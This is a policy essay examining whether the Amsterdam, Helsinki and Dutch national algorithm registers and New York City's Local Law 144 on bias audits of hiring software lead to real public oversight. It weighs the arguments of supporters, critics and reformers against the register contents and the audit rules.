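# Did public algorithm registers and local bias-audit laws produce oversight?

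## What the registers and New York's hiring-audit law require

Algorithm registers and bias-audit laws are meant to make automated systems accountable by publishing information about them. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, describing each one's purpose, data and safeguards. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first ones in September 2020. A bias-audit law requires the users of a tool to publish measurements of how it treats different groups. New York City passed the first such law, Local Law 144, in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote.

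The registers and the New York law both require publication in the hope that someone outside the organisation running a system can learn that it is in use, judge it on sound evidence, and get it changed or stopped. Neither sets a performance standard that a system must meet, so any correction has to come from people who read what the operators publish.

### The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers

The two cities launched their registers together on 28 September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company whose tools help public agencies explain their AI, developed both (The Next Web, 2020). The registers listed eight systems in total, and Amsterdam's was still a beta version.

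Amsterdam listed three algorithms, which the city-news site TheMayor.eu described. The first used image recognition to read number plates filmed by cars driving past the city's 150,000 official parking spaces, so that the city could check the plates against a national register of parking rights. The second sorted residents' reports about public space by picking out words such as "waste" or "sidewalk", guessing the category and sending each report to the matching department. The third estimated which reports of illegal holiday rentals were most likely to be right, so that enforcement staff could look into those first.

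Helsinki's register, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, listed five systems. Three chatbots answered questions about parking, maternity care and health centres, a fourth recommended books at the Oodi central library, and a stock-management system helped distribute the library service's 1.8 million items among its branches. These systems posed little risk to residents. According to the register, the parking chatbot follows rule-based conversation paths and the stock-management system handles no personal data about customers. By contrast, Amsterdam's parking and rental systems can lead to a fine or an investigation.

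Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, told Silicon Canals that the city had picked three uses that were very visible and affected everyone. His colleague Linda van de Fliert said they were a good mix because one had much of its code documented in public and another ran on a supplier's software. Departments could decide whether to add more. The AI newsletter The Batch reported that city agencies took part voluntarily and that Amsterdam and Helsinki used different criteria for inclusion, with Helsinki including simple programs that experts might not call AI. DataEthics' *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* reported more than thirty AI projects under way in the two cities.

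An entry opens with a plain-language overview. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) lists the details that follow: the datasets, how the system processes them, the steps taken to ensure inclusion, the risks, and the role of human staff. Amsterdam also named who was accountable and linked to the code where it could. Visitors to either register could send feedback.

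How much a reader learns from a register depends on the entry. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) recounts that Amsterdam folded its register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025. The city's holiday-rental system is now described there, on the Algorithm Register page *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. Amsterdam lets people rent out a home for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four guests at a time. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports a suspected breach, the model estimates the risk that the report is right. The page identifies the model as a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It lists the inputs almost field by field, including the occupants' names and dates of birth, the floor area and number of rooms, and the findings of earlier investigations. It also explains that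 staff see which factors raised or lowered an estimate, and that inspectors decide after a field visit whether anyone has broken the rules.

A reader can work out from the page what goes into the ranking, but not whether the ranking is any good. The page has no error rate and no comparison of how the model ranks different groups of residents, and the city left the field for impact assessments blank. The page also lists the algorithm as out of use, without giving a reason.

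The parking entry, *Tax enforcement* in the Algorithm Register, is fuller. It identifies the main risk as a misread number plate leading to an undeserved fine, and explains that drivers have six weeks to object in writing through a website that shows the photographs. But the right to object comes with the fine, whether or not anyone reads the register. An objection can cancel that one fine without changing the system that issued it.

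### Local Law 144

New York's law began with the same worry about government systems. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, traces it to long and troubled efforts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent. Those efforts turned to commercial hiring software in early 2020. The City Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021, and it became law after the mayor neither approved nor rejected it within thirty days.

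The law took effect on 1 January 2023, while the city agency in charge of it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), was still writing the rules. DCWP had published drafts in September and December 2022. It issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July, after postponing it twice, according to the legal blog Byte Back.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. An AEDT is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or promotion. The law does not cover spreadsheets, calculators, junk-mail filters, software that helps decide on pay, work assignments or dismissal, or software that searches a CV bank for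 people who have not applied. The job must also have a tie to the city, usually an office there.

A great deal hangs on "substantially assist", which the statute leaves undefined. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the whole phrase three meanings, any one of which is enough:

1. the employer relies on the software's output alone;
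2. the employer uses the output as one criterion among several, and gives it more weight than any other;
3. the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision.

An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, the score carries no more weight than either of the others, so the same software needs no audit unless its score can overrule them. Applicants don't see these weights. The employer decides whether the law applies, which explains much of why so few audits appeared.

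DCWP moved this boundary in both directions while drafting the rules. Its September 2022 version also covered software that an employer used to "modify" a human conclusion. Later versions dropped that word, which excluded tools that influence a recruiter who still makes the final decision. But the final rules broadened the technical criteria by removing a condition in both drafts, which had covered only models that their makers refined through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data.

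An employer whose tool does fall under the law has three duties.

An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the year before its use. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Beyond that, nobody vets auditors, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) keeps no approved list. One member of the public, commenting on the second draft in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, objected that audit firms have their own commercial interests and that auditors in finance have to follow rules themselves.

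The audit has to use records from real use of the tool. Employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the shared audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data. DCWP has not set a threshold for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. Auditors writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in 2023 that the rules also set no minimum for an employer's share of a pooled dataset, so almost any contribution would seem to be enough.

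Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit that gives its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The summary must be in the jobs section of the employer's website, or linked from there, and stay up for at least six months after the tool is last used. The city does not collect these summaries in one place, so a reader has to check each employer's site.

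At least ten business days before using the tool to assess applicants who live in the city, employers must notify them of its use and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the jobs page is enough, and it need not mention a particular job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the rules, the law does not require employers to provide one.

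The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 times 365) and notes that federal action or a private discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer far more. The law places these obligations on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build most of the tools.

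Local Law 144 sets no maximum permitted disparity. In June 2023 guidance, the City of New York said that the law does not require employers to stop using a tool whose audit indicates unequal effects, or to take any other particular action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and the four-fifths rule

The audit itself is simple arithmetic. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides that by the rate of the group that does best. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance:

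- selection rate for men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- selection rate for women: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4
- impact ratio for women: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The men have a ratio of 1 because they are the best-performing group. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates. DCWP's first draft compared average scores instead. Because the median only splits people into an upper and a lower half, the ratio can miss differences within each half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the twenty highest scores all belong to men and an employer that interviews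 only the top twenty would interview no women.

One of DCWP's worked examples concerns a tool that picks applicants for interviews. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979 against men, and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84. The only ratio below 0.8 in the tables is 0.789, for Native American women. It is based on 17 applicants, of whom 7 advanced, and if one more had advanced it would have been about 0.90. An auditor could also have left these women out of the ratio calculations, because they make up less than 1 percent of the data and the rules allow the exclusion of any group below 2 percent, provided the summary gives a justification and the group's numbers.

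The other example is a tool that scores "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, although the groups are again tiny. An employer with these results would comply with Local Law 144 once it published them.

The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, a convention of US employment practice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets the threshold at 80 percent of the selection rate for the most successful group, and federal agencies have generally treated a lower rate as a sign of adverse impact that deserves a closer look. In the example of the 100 men and 100 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8. If only 39 women had advanced, it would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

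Falling above or below the line does not settle whether a tool is lawful, partly because the ratio ignores sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the line, but chance could easily have produced the gap. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the line, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

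Courts have also considered more than numbers in disparate impact cases, which challenge practices that appear neutral but burden one group more than another. Knappenberger (2026) summarised the traditional test for Courthouse News in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The person suing first had to show a significant statistical disparity and tie it to a specific practice. The employer could answer that the practice served a legitimate business purpose. The case then depended on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first stage. Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule.

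In June 2026, Knappenberger reported, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared unconstitutional the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 21 July, according to Morrissette's *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026), the EEOC also voted to propose scrapping the EEO-1, the form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. New York's Local Law 144 borrows its racial and sex categories from that form, so the city may have to write its own if the form disappears. The city's ban on discrimination does not depend on the federal guidelines or the form.

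### From disclosure to oversight

Public disclosure leads to oversight only if the operator lists the system, the information is accurate, somebody reads it, and that reader can force a change.

Whether a system is listed depends on who decides what belongs on the list. In 2020, departments in Amsterdam and Helsinki decided which of their own systems to list, and in New York each employer determines whether the hiring-audit law covers its own tool. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in the Canadian government's register and argues that such a list is not a neutral record of what a government does, because its design determines what anyone can be held to account for. A resident who finds nothing about a system in a register cannot tell whether the city has no such system or has not listed it.

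Accuracy depends partly on checking. City staff write the register entries about their own systems. The Dutch interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations fill in the national register, Digital Government reported in April 2026. In New York an outside auditor calculates the figures, but from data that the employer or vendor supplies. Even correct figures can be a poor basis for judging a tool, as with the one whose median does not show that its top twenty are all men.

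The register and the hiring law were meant for different readers. Baron counted on the thousands of people who work in Amsterdam's technology industry to look at the register, rather than the whole city. Local Law 144 relies on job applicants, who are supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply and so give employers a reason to buy fairer tools. That is hard for applicants who need the job. *Null Compliance* also points out that no law makes employers disclose how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant who wants to avoid the software has nothing to compare it with.

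Both instruments are weakest in the power they give people to force a change. A resident of Amsterdam or Helsinki who dislikes an entry can send feedback, which the city is free to ignore, or go outside the register to a councillor, a journalist or a court. A New York applicant can complain to DCWP about a missing audit or notice, but DCWP enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify. An applicant who reads in a properly published audit that a tool passes women at half the rate of men has no grounds for complaint under Local Law 144. That would be a discrimination claim, which DCWP would refer to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

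Having to publish can also improve a system even if nobody reads what is published. Baron told Silicon Canals that it "forces us to apply a certain level of hygiene in our code", and a company that expects to post its impact ratios may drop a bad tool before the audit. These effects may be worth having, but they are not oversight, because the operator alone still decides what needs fixing and outsiders cannot know what it chose not to fix.

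## Three views on whether publication produces oversight

Supporters of the registers and of New York City's Local Law 144 think that publication makes the operators of algorithms accountable. Critics think it replaces accountability, because a city or an employer that has published something can look supervised when nobody is supervising it. Reformers think publication could work and blame badly designed rules for the disappointing results. These labels fit arguments better than people, since several researchers defend one part of the New York law and attack another.

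### The case for publication

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also defended Ger Baron's point about hygiene, that having to publish keeps an operator careful. His editorial, *AI as a Public Service*, appeared less than a month after the two cities launched their registers. Floridi treated AI as ordinary technology that a city can run like a utility, under rules it already has. He didn't mind that the registers held only eight entries, because the cities could add more and other cities could copy the format. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) quotes and attacks his boldest claim, that the fact "that someone may be watching is sufficient to make a positive difference".

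This is a claim about deterrence, so it holds only if officials believe that someone might read the entry, could recognise the fault from what it contains, and could then make trouble for them. These chances multiply, so if each is one in five, an official faces less than a 1 percent chance of any consequence. Where registration is voluntary, as it was in both cities, an official with something to hide can avoid even that risk by leaving the system off the register. Floridi himself doubted that transparency alone would earn trust. He wanted residents to take part from the design stage and their feedback to have consequences, but the registers guaranteed neither.

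The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* gives seven goals for the national register, beginning with trust in government. Most of the others aim to help readers learn how government processes work and check them more easily. Another is that filling in an entry forces officials to explain a decision process in understandable language. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's team for digital rights and ethics, told Digital Government that the government takes decisions on people's behalf, and that people who cannot find out how an algorithm contributed to a decision cannot effectively challenge it. Suzie Kewal, head of AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, added that the register gives regulators a starting point.

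Publication is a precondition of oversight, because nobody can contest a system without knowing that it exists. The officials say so themselves, and Kewal calls registration "just the starting point". The government's page lists the register alongside a supervisor (the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which coordinates the monitoring of algorithms), a framework of requirements for public bodies, and a legal duty to disclose. The government announced that duty in December 2022, but the page still describes it as something to come. The official case therefore depends on all four measures, and if any of the other three failed, the register would list systems without producing oversight.

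Trust is also an odd first goal for an oversight tool. A register that works will sometimes expose a bad system and reduce trust in the government. Listing only harmless chatbots might raise trust without making the government more trustworthy.

Supporters expected the registers to expand beyond chatbots. Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, promised that the city's register would ultimately include all its algorithms, according to Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI*. Cities for Digital Rights, a coalition of cities, expected the same of both registers in *AI as Public Service*. The supporters' case should therefore be judged by the later lists rather than the first eight entries.

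Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored Local Law 144, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices and promote equality, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 16 experts and practitioners working with the new audits. The argument for the law is that applicants would avoid tools they knew were biased, regulators could act on published impact ratios, and a paid market for audits would spread good practice, even without strict limits on how vendors design their software.

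Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, took part in the deliberations that led to the law (Stoyanovich, 2023) and defended it, with reservations. In NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology*, she argued that it "supports informed consent", which job applicants had lacked, and gives them at least a limited way to challenge the process. She told Fortune (2021) that the best parts were the requirements to tell people that a computer is evaluating them and where their data goes. She was less confident about the audits, but argued that the city should start because nobody would learn how to audit hiring software by waiting. An auditor in *Auditing Work* similarly called the law "the first pancake", a bad first attempt that has to be made before better ones.

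The argument from experiment is the strongest of these, because it requires only that somebody learns from the first attempt. The argument from informed consent requires much more, since applicants must find the notice, understand the ratios and have somewhere else to apply. *Null Compliance* compares the notices to online privacy disclosures, which researchers calculated would take each person hundreds of hours a year to read. It also cites research in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. If notices about hiring software had a similar effect, they would discourage some of the people they are supposed to protect from applying. An employer with a thousand applicants for one post may also not notice if twenty decide not to apply.

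The argument about regulators rests mainly on the EEOC, which ordinarily sees such figures only after somebody complains. Publication could give the agency evidence it has the power to act on, but in 2026 the EEOC looks much less willing to do so, as it moves to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines. Private lawsuits remain possible. Some of the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* expected published reports to contribute to them, although another thought an injured applicant could not meet the burden of proof.

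The threat of a lawsuit also gives employers a reason to keep quiet. An employer with a poor ratio has a financial reason to publish only if the expected fine for silence exceeds the expected cost of the claims that the ratio invites. Suppose it sees a 1 percent chance that DCWP will impose the theoretical maximum of $547,500 for a year of violations. The expected fine is $5,475. If publishing adds a 2 percent chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, the expected cost is $20,000, and silence is cheaper. The probabilities and claim size are illustrative, but *Null Compliance* describes the same incentive and notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they disclose. A tougher discrimination regulator would make published ratios more useful, but fewer employers would publish them unless the fine for silence also rose.

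Supporters of a market in audits can point to accounting and pollution control, where outside auditors are routine, but those fields also show the risks. *Null Compliance* reports that researchers have found fabricated air-quality data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York has no comparable rule, and the employer, who wants a presentable report, pays for the audit. Still, *Auditing Work* reports that some auditors said the job changed their clients. One said the audits got companies to write down what their systems were and start thinking about responsible use. That is a benefit if it lasts, though job applicants have no part in it.

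### The case that publication replaces accountability

In *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to Floridi, Cath and Jansen accuse the registers' supporters of "ethics theater". In their view, a register makes a government look open while the government goes on using algorithms as before.

Much of Cath and Jansen's evidence concerns what the registers left out. Amsterdam's register covered the city's own parking cars but none of the commercial vehicles that scan the same streets. It included a city experiment in monitoring crowds but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same locations. Neither register listed any system used in welfare or law enforcement. Cath and Jansen are right about these omissions, but their description of the entries as "largely uncontentious" seems too generous, because one entry is a model that helps decide whose home the city investigates for illegal holiday rental.

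That gap was clear in the Netherlands. In 2020 a group of activists and campaigning lawyers won a court case against a national system for detecting welfare fraud, whose workings the government had largely kept secret. In 2021 the government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying partly on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of child benefit fraud. Cath and Jansen doubted that a register would have listed the welfare fraud system, and predicted that political pressures would keep the most sensitive systems off registers.

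European law gives the prediction some support. The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) point out in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. Legislators kept this exclusion even when they made registration compulsory. Entries can also become less visible. In 2021, while Cath and Jansen were preparing their reply, Amsterdam took two entries off the register's home page, including one for a system that monitored social distancing. Cath and Jansen could find no reason for the removals.

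They respond to Floridi's claim about watching by arguing that a small number of underfunded experts, campaign groups and journalists were already investigating government algorithms before the register existed. Transparency sometimes leads to accountability, they say, but usually through these people, who doubted that the register's entries would contain enough information. The fraud-detection case fits this account, since the activists won it before Amsterdam had a register. It also shows how much a determined outsider can achieve in court, which is an argument for legal powers rather than against publication.

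Cath and Jansen's most radical objection is that a register presents the existence of its systems as a given. A reader of the parking entry can ask whether the software misreads number plates, but nothing in the entry's form prompts the question of whether a city should photograph every parked car. Cath and Jansen connect this with what they call a "just do it" culture in Dutch government, in which officials build a system first and account for it afterwards. They argue that a register can make this order look responsible.

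This objection is weaker than it seems, because campaigners who want a city to abolish a system must first know about it, and a register entry can give them a description to challenge. Amsterdam also told Digital Government that its internal quality checks begin by asking whether the city should want a system at all. That discussion takes place among officials, so it is not the political debate that Cath and Jansen want. The remaining problem is mostly timing. If a city had to publish an entry before it built or bought a system, residents could oppose the whole idea. Peljto and colleagues note that the Dutch standard permits but does not require registration before deployment, and that a 2025 proposal for a German national register would exclude planned systems.

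The charge that the registers are theater requires evidence that a register reassured somebody or displaced a stronger measure, and Cath and Jansen show neither. A register with missing entries deceives people only if they think it is complete. *Dutch Comfort* mainly shows Floridi being overly enthusiastic about the registers, while the city employees Cath and Jansen spoke to were frank about the limits. Cath and Jansen themselves call the registers a laudable first step, say that it was too early to assess any positive effect, and hope that the experiment succeeds.

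Critics of the New York law worried that a weak audit would give a biased tool undeserved credibility. In November 2020, the council was considering an early draft of the bill, which would have regulated the sale of hiring tools. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) testified that the draft would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020), a campaign group, called the audit a "pro forma step" after which a company with biased results could go on selling its product. The council later moved the duties from vendors to employers, but the final law still allows the use of a tool regardless of its impact ratio.

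An audit can mislead people only if they take it as proof that a tool is unbiased, and some journalists did. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law doesn't require such proof. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and vendors encouraging similar impressions, and they call this danger "audit washing". The misreporting makes the worry more than hypothetical, but it doesn't establish that applicants, buyers or judges trusted audited tools more than they would have trusted a vendor's unaudited sales pitch.

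### The case for better rules

Reformers accept most of these complaints but argue that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York tested badly designed disclosure. They therefore consider the results weak evidence of what a well-designed version would do.

*Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (Pénicaud, 2025), which surveyed 34 registers in the EU, gives the fullest list of demands for government registers. As Peljto and colleagues summarise it, Pénicaud wants one central register with compulsory entries, including for systems in development and retired systems. Pénicaud also wants civil society to help define the categories and agencies to explain any field they leave empty. Such a rule would have required Amsterdam to explain the blank impact-assessment field in its holiday-rental entry. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch took a related position on the draft AI Act in *Ensure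 consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023), calling a public EU database a necessary first step but not yet sufficient.

The first proposed change to New York's law is to widen its scope. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rules, objected that they covered only software that replaces human judgement entirely or predominantly. Most hiring tools sort a pool of candidates from which a person then chooses, so most applicants who receive a score would have no protection. *Null Compliance* proposes to define the law's scope by a tool's purpose, so that any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. Employers using the same software would then have the same duty to publish, which is not always the case now.

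*Auditing Work* recommends a central archive run by the regulator, duties on vendors as well as employers, better access to data, and professional standards for auditors. It also suggests a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, including central archives and standard formats. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, the auditors Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) offer other cities lessons on metrics, data reliability and the range of groups an audit should include. They work for Eticas, which developed software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the spread of such laws.

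The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. This is somewhat encouraging for reformers, because the law has not yet been tested with effective enforcement.

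Their case assumes that someone can clearly define which systems the law covers. Once registration is compulsory, the dispute is no longer about whether to register but about what counts as an algorithm, and the EU's experience is not encouraging. Peljto and colleagues report that European Commission guidelines from February 2025 gave linear and logistic regression as examples of techniques that are not AI. Both are standard ways of turning a person's characteristics into a risk score. Under a law that follows those guidelines, an agency could rank benefit claimants with a simple statistical model and not have to register it. Defining scope by purpose, as *Null Compliance* suggests for hiring, avoids this problem.

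Some of the flaws that reformers tend to treat as mistakes were outcomes that industry wanted. *Auditing Work* examined 46 public comments on the New York rules from January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the test of whether software "substantially assists" a decision, but industry asked to keep it, and it stayed. Vendors lobbied for narrower definitions and more control over the audits, while labour unions were barely represented. A council that tried to repair the law would face lobbying from the same companies. The city could not fix one flaw in any case, since most vendors are based elsewhere and New York has no power to regulate them. Civil society groups had also not agreed on whether the city should revise the law or scrap it.

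An archive, a standard format and a wider scope would improve disclosure, but several of the other proposed repairs go beyond publication. *Null Compliance* suggests that a better law could also set a minimum impact ratio and would give every applicant the right to refuse the software. A minimum ratio would forbid tools that fall below it, whether or not anybody reads the audit. If only that kind of rule changes what employers do, the critics were right about publication, and the reformers have found a substitute for it.

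*Beyond transparency*, an article in Compact, a magazine published by the consultancy KPMG, argues that agencies should use their registers mainly to assess and control their own risks, with a designated supervisor checking them, not necessarily in public. It argues that public scrutiny is slow and demands too much of outsiders, so some high-risk algorithms may escape it entirely. One entry in the Dutch register, for a system that reads number plates, addressed proportionality only by stating that the software supplemented manual enforcement. Consultancies sell this kind of advice, but independent research supports it. Peljto and colleagues conclude from earlier studies, including interviews by Nieuwenhuizen in the Netherlands, that registers work better as internal tools than as a means of public scrutiny. An outside supervisor with real powers could still provide oversight under the article's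 plan.

### Where the evidence could decide

Supporters, critics and reformers disagree partly about values, such as whether a city should use predictive software on its residents at all, and much of their remaining disagreement is about facts.

1. Which systems do the lists leave out? Supporters need the registers to have grown towards systems that can start an investigation or stop a benefit. If the lists grew longer but those systems stayed off them, Cath and Jansen's prediction was right. If they appeared only where a law required it, the reformers have the better explanation.

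2. Do employers publish bad results? A set of good impact ratios proves little if the poor ones are in a drawer. Supporters need employers with low ratios to publish about as readily as the rest. Evidence that employers paid for audits and then withheld them would count heavily against the theory behind Local Law 144. It would leave critics and reformers to argue about whether higher fines could bring the audits out.

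3. Can a competent outsider judge a system from what its operator publishes? If a statistician could use the entries and audits to tell a good tool from a bad one, the worry about undeserved credit would lose much of its force. If the figures are too thin or too easy to arrange, the next thing to establish is whether better rules would have fixed them or whether operators control too much of the data.

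4. Who reads the material, and what can they do with it? Local Law 144 needs applicants who change where they apply, or regulators and lawyers who open cases. The registers can manage with fewer readers, provided that some of them are journalists, councillors or supervisors who can get an answer. Floridi's argument needs no readers at all, but it does need officials who drop or alter systems because they expect some. Interviews with those officials could support it.

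5. Did publication change or stop a system? The clearest evidence would be a sequence in which an outsider read an entry or an audit, objected, and got the operator to act. A city that drops a model after its own tests has shown good judgement, but its register gets credit only if the prospect of publication affected the decision. Critics have something to prove here too. Their claim of replacement would gain from a case in which officials cited a register entry or a published audit as a reason not to investigate further. Without such cases, the evidence would support only the milder complaint that publication achieves little.

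6. Does a well-made rule do better? This separates reformers from critics, who otherwise explain the same failures in different ways. Britain made its algorithmic transparency standard compulsory for all central government departments in 2024, and New York has promised to enforce its law properly. If compulsory, enforced disclosure fills the lists and outsiders then get systems changed, the reformers are right. If it fills the lists and nothing else happens, they cannot go on blaming the drafting.

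## How many government systems the registers list

The registers have grown since their first eight entries. Amsterdam began with three algorithms in 2020 and had 61 in the Dutch national register by April 2026. The national register held 1,275 descriptions in March 2026, according to the Algorithm Register, nearly twice as many as at the start of 2025. Public bodies add entries voluntarily, because no Dutch law yet requires them to list their algorithms.

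Supporters expected registers to progress from listing chatbots to listing systems that can start an investigation or stop a benefit, and the Dutch national register has done so. Its first ten entries all concern social assistance. Nearly all come from Stichting Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that compares municipalities' lists of benefit recipients with data from other agencies. One of its algorithms checks whether a recipient owns more than the law allows. Others look for recipients who share a house with other adults, could get student finance instead, or are in prison. The foundation passes what it finds to the municipality, which may then reduce or stop the benefit.

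Cath and Jansen predicted that political pressure would keep the most sensitive systems off the registers. They were at least partly wrong about welfare systems, and members of parliament instead spent years pushing ministries to fill the register. The register is long, but it may still list only a small share of the government's systems. Nobody in the Netherlands has a full count to compare it with.

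### What Amsterdam fills in and leaves blank

Few governments have kept an algorithm register for longer than Amsterdam. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page briefly describes each algorithm and lists its category, its status, the date of its latest change and any impact assessments the city has carried out.

The national register has three categories: high-risk AI systems, as defined by the EU's AI Act; impactful algorithms; and "other", which covers everything else. The defence ministry explains that impactful algorithms have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies a person or group. Amsterdam classes 32 of its algorithms as impactful, 29 as other and none as high-risk AI. It lists 45 as in use, 11 as out of use and 5 as in development, so it already registers retired and planned systems, as Pénicaud wants every agency to do.

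The list now includes more than showpieces. It has software for locating lampposts and modelling groundwater, but also a tool that deducts other income from social assistance, a system that builds a combined picture of low-income households for the poverty department, and an analysis of where the city needs surveillance cameras. It also includes dashboards on demonstrations and on orders banning people from an area.

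The impact-assessment field is blank in 33 of the 61 entries. Twenty-two of these are in the "other" category, where a city can reasonably decide that a system such as a map of lampposts needs no assessment. Amsterdam calls the remaining 11 algorithms impactful. Six of them are out of use, including the model for illegal holiday rentals. The five still in use include image recognition for an advertising tax, a system for enforcing the speed limit on the canals, and software that compares faces to catch people registering with a look-alike's identity document. By contrast, the entry for a tool that removes people and number plates from street images lists a data protection assessment.

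When a field is blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody assessed the system or someone did and forgot to enter it. This doubt is more serious for a face-comparison tool than for a lamppost map.

Where Amsterdam fills in the field, it usually names a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to personal data. Only three entries name the IAMA, a broader Dutch assessment of an algorithm's effects on human rights. They cover a retired tool that screened applications for social assistance, AI-generated video presenters, and software that spots heavy objects on weak bridges and quay walls. The field gives only the assessment's name. The Dutch transparency foundation Open State and its partner The Green Land complained in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that the national register contained no assessments, only statements that agencies had made them.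 In December 2024, 127 of the register's 610 entries reported a data protection assessment and 15 an IAMA.

The categories can also be misleading. Amsterdam describes a camera system for detecting waste as having "a low impact" but files it under impactful algorithms. A journalist who filtered the list for impactful algorithms would find that system, but might miss a high-impact one if the city had filed it under another category.

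Amsterdam's staff last edited 58 of the 61 entries in the city's register between 9 and 17 September 2025, and the other three earlier that year. By April 2026, they had not added or changed anything for half a year. The city probably updates the register in occasional rounds, so residents may be reading about last year's systems. It is also possible that the city did not buy or alter any algorithms in that time.

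### Estimates of what is missing

Open State gives the lowest estimate, that Dutch agencies had published less than 2 percent of their impactful algorithms. Of the 610 entries on 2 December 2024, 286 described impactful algorithms and 25 described high-risk AI. Open State compared the 286 with an estimated 16,000 impactful algorithms across Dutch government.

The 16,000 figure assumes an average of ten systems for each of 1,600 public bodies; nobody counted the systems. That average is a rough one from the developers of the IAMA, who suggested about five for a smaller municipality, 20 for a larger one, and 20 to 30 for an agency that carries out government programmes. The estimate of how much the register covers depends mostly on this average. If the true average were two, the total would be 3,200, and the 311 impactful and high-risk entries would cover almost 10 percent of it.

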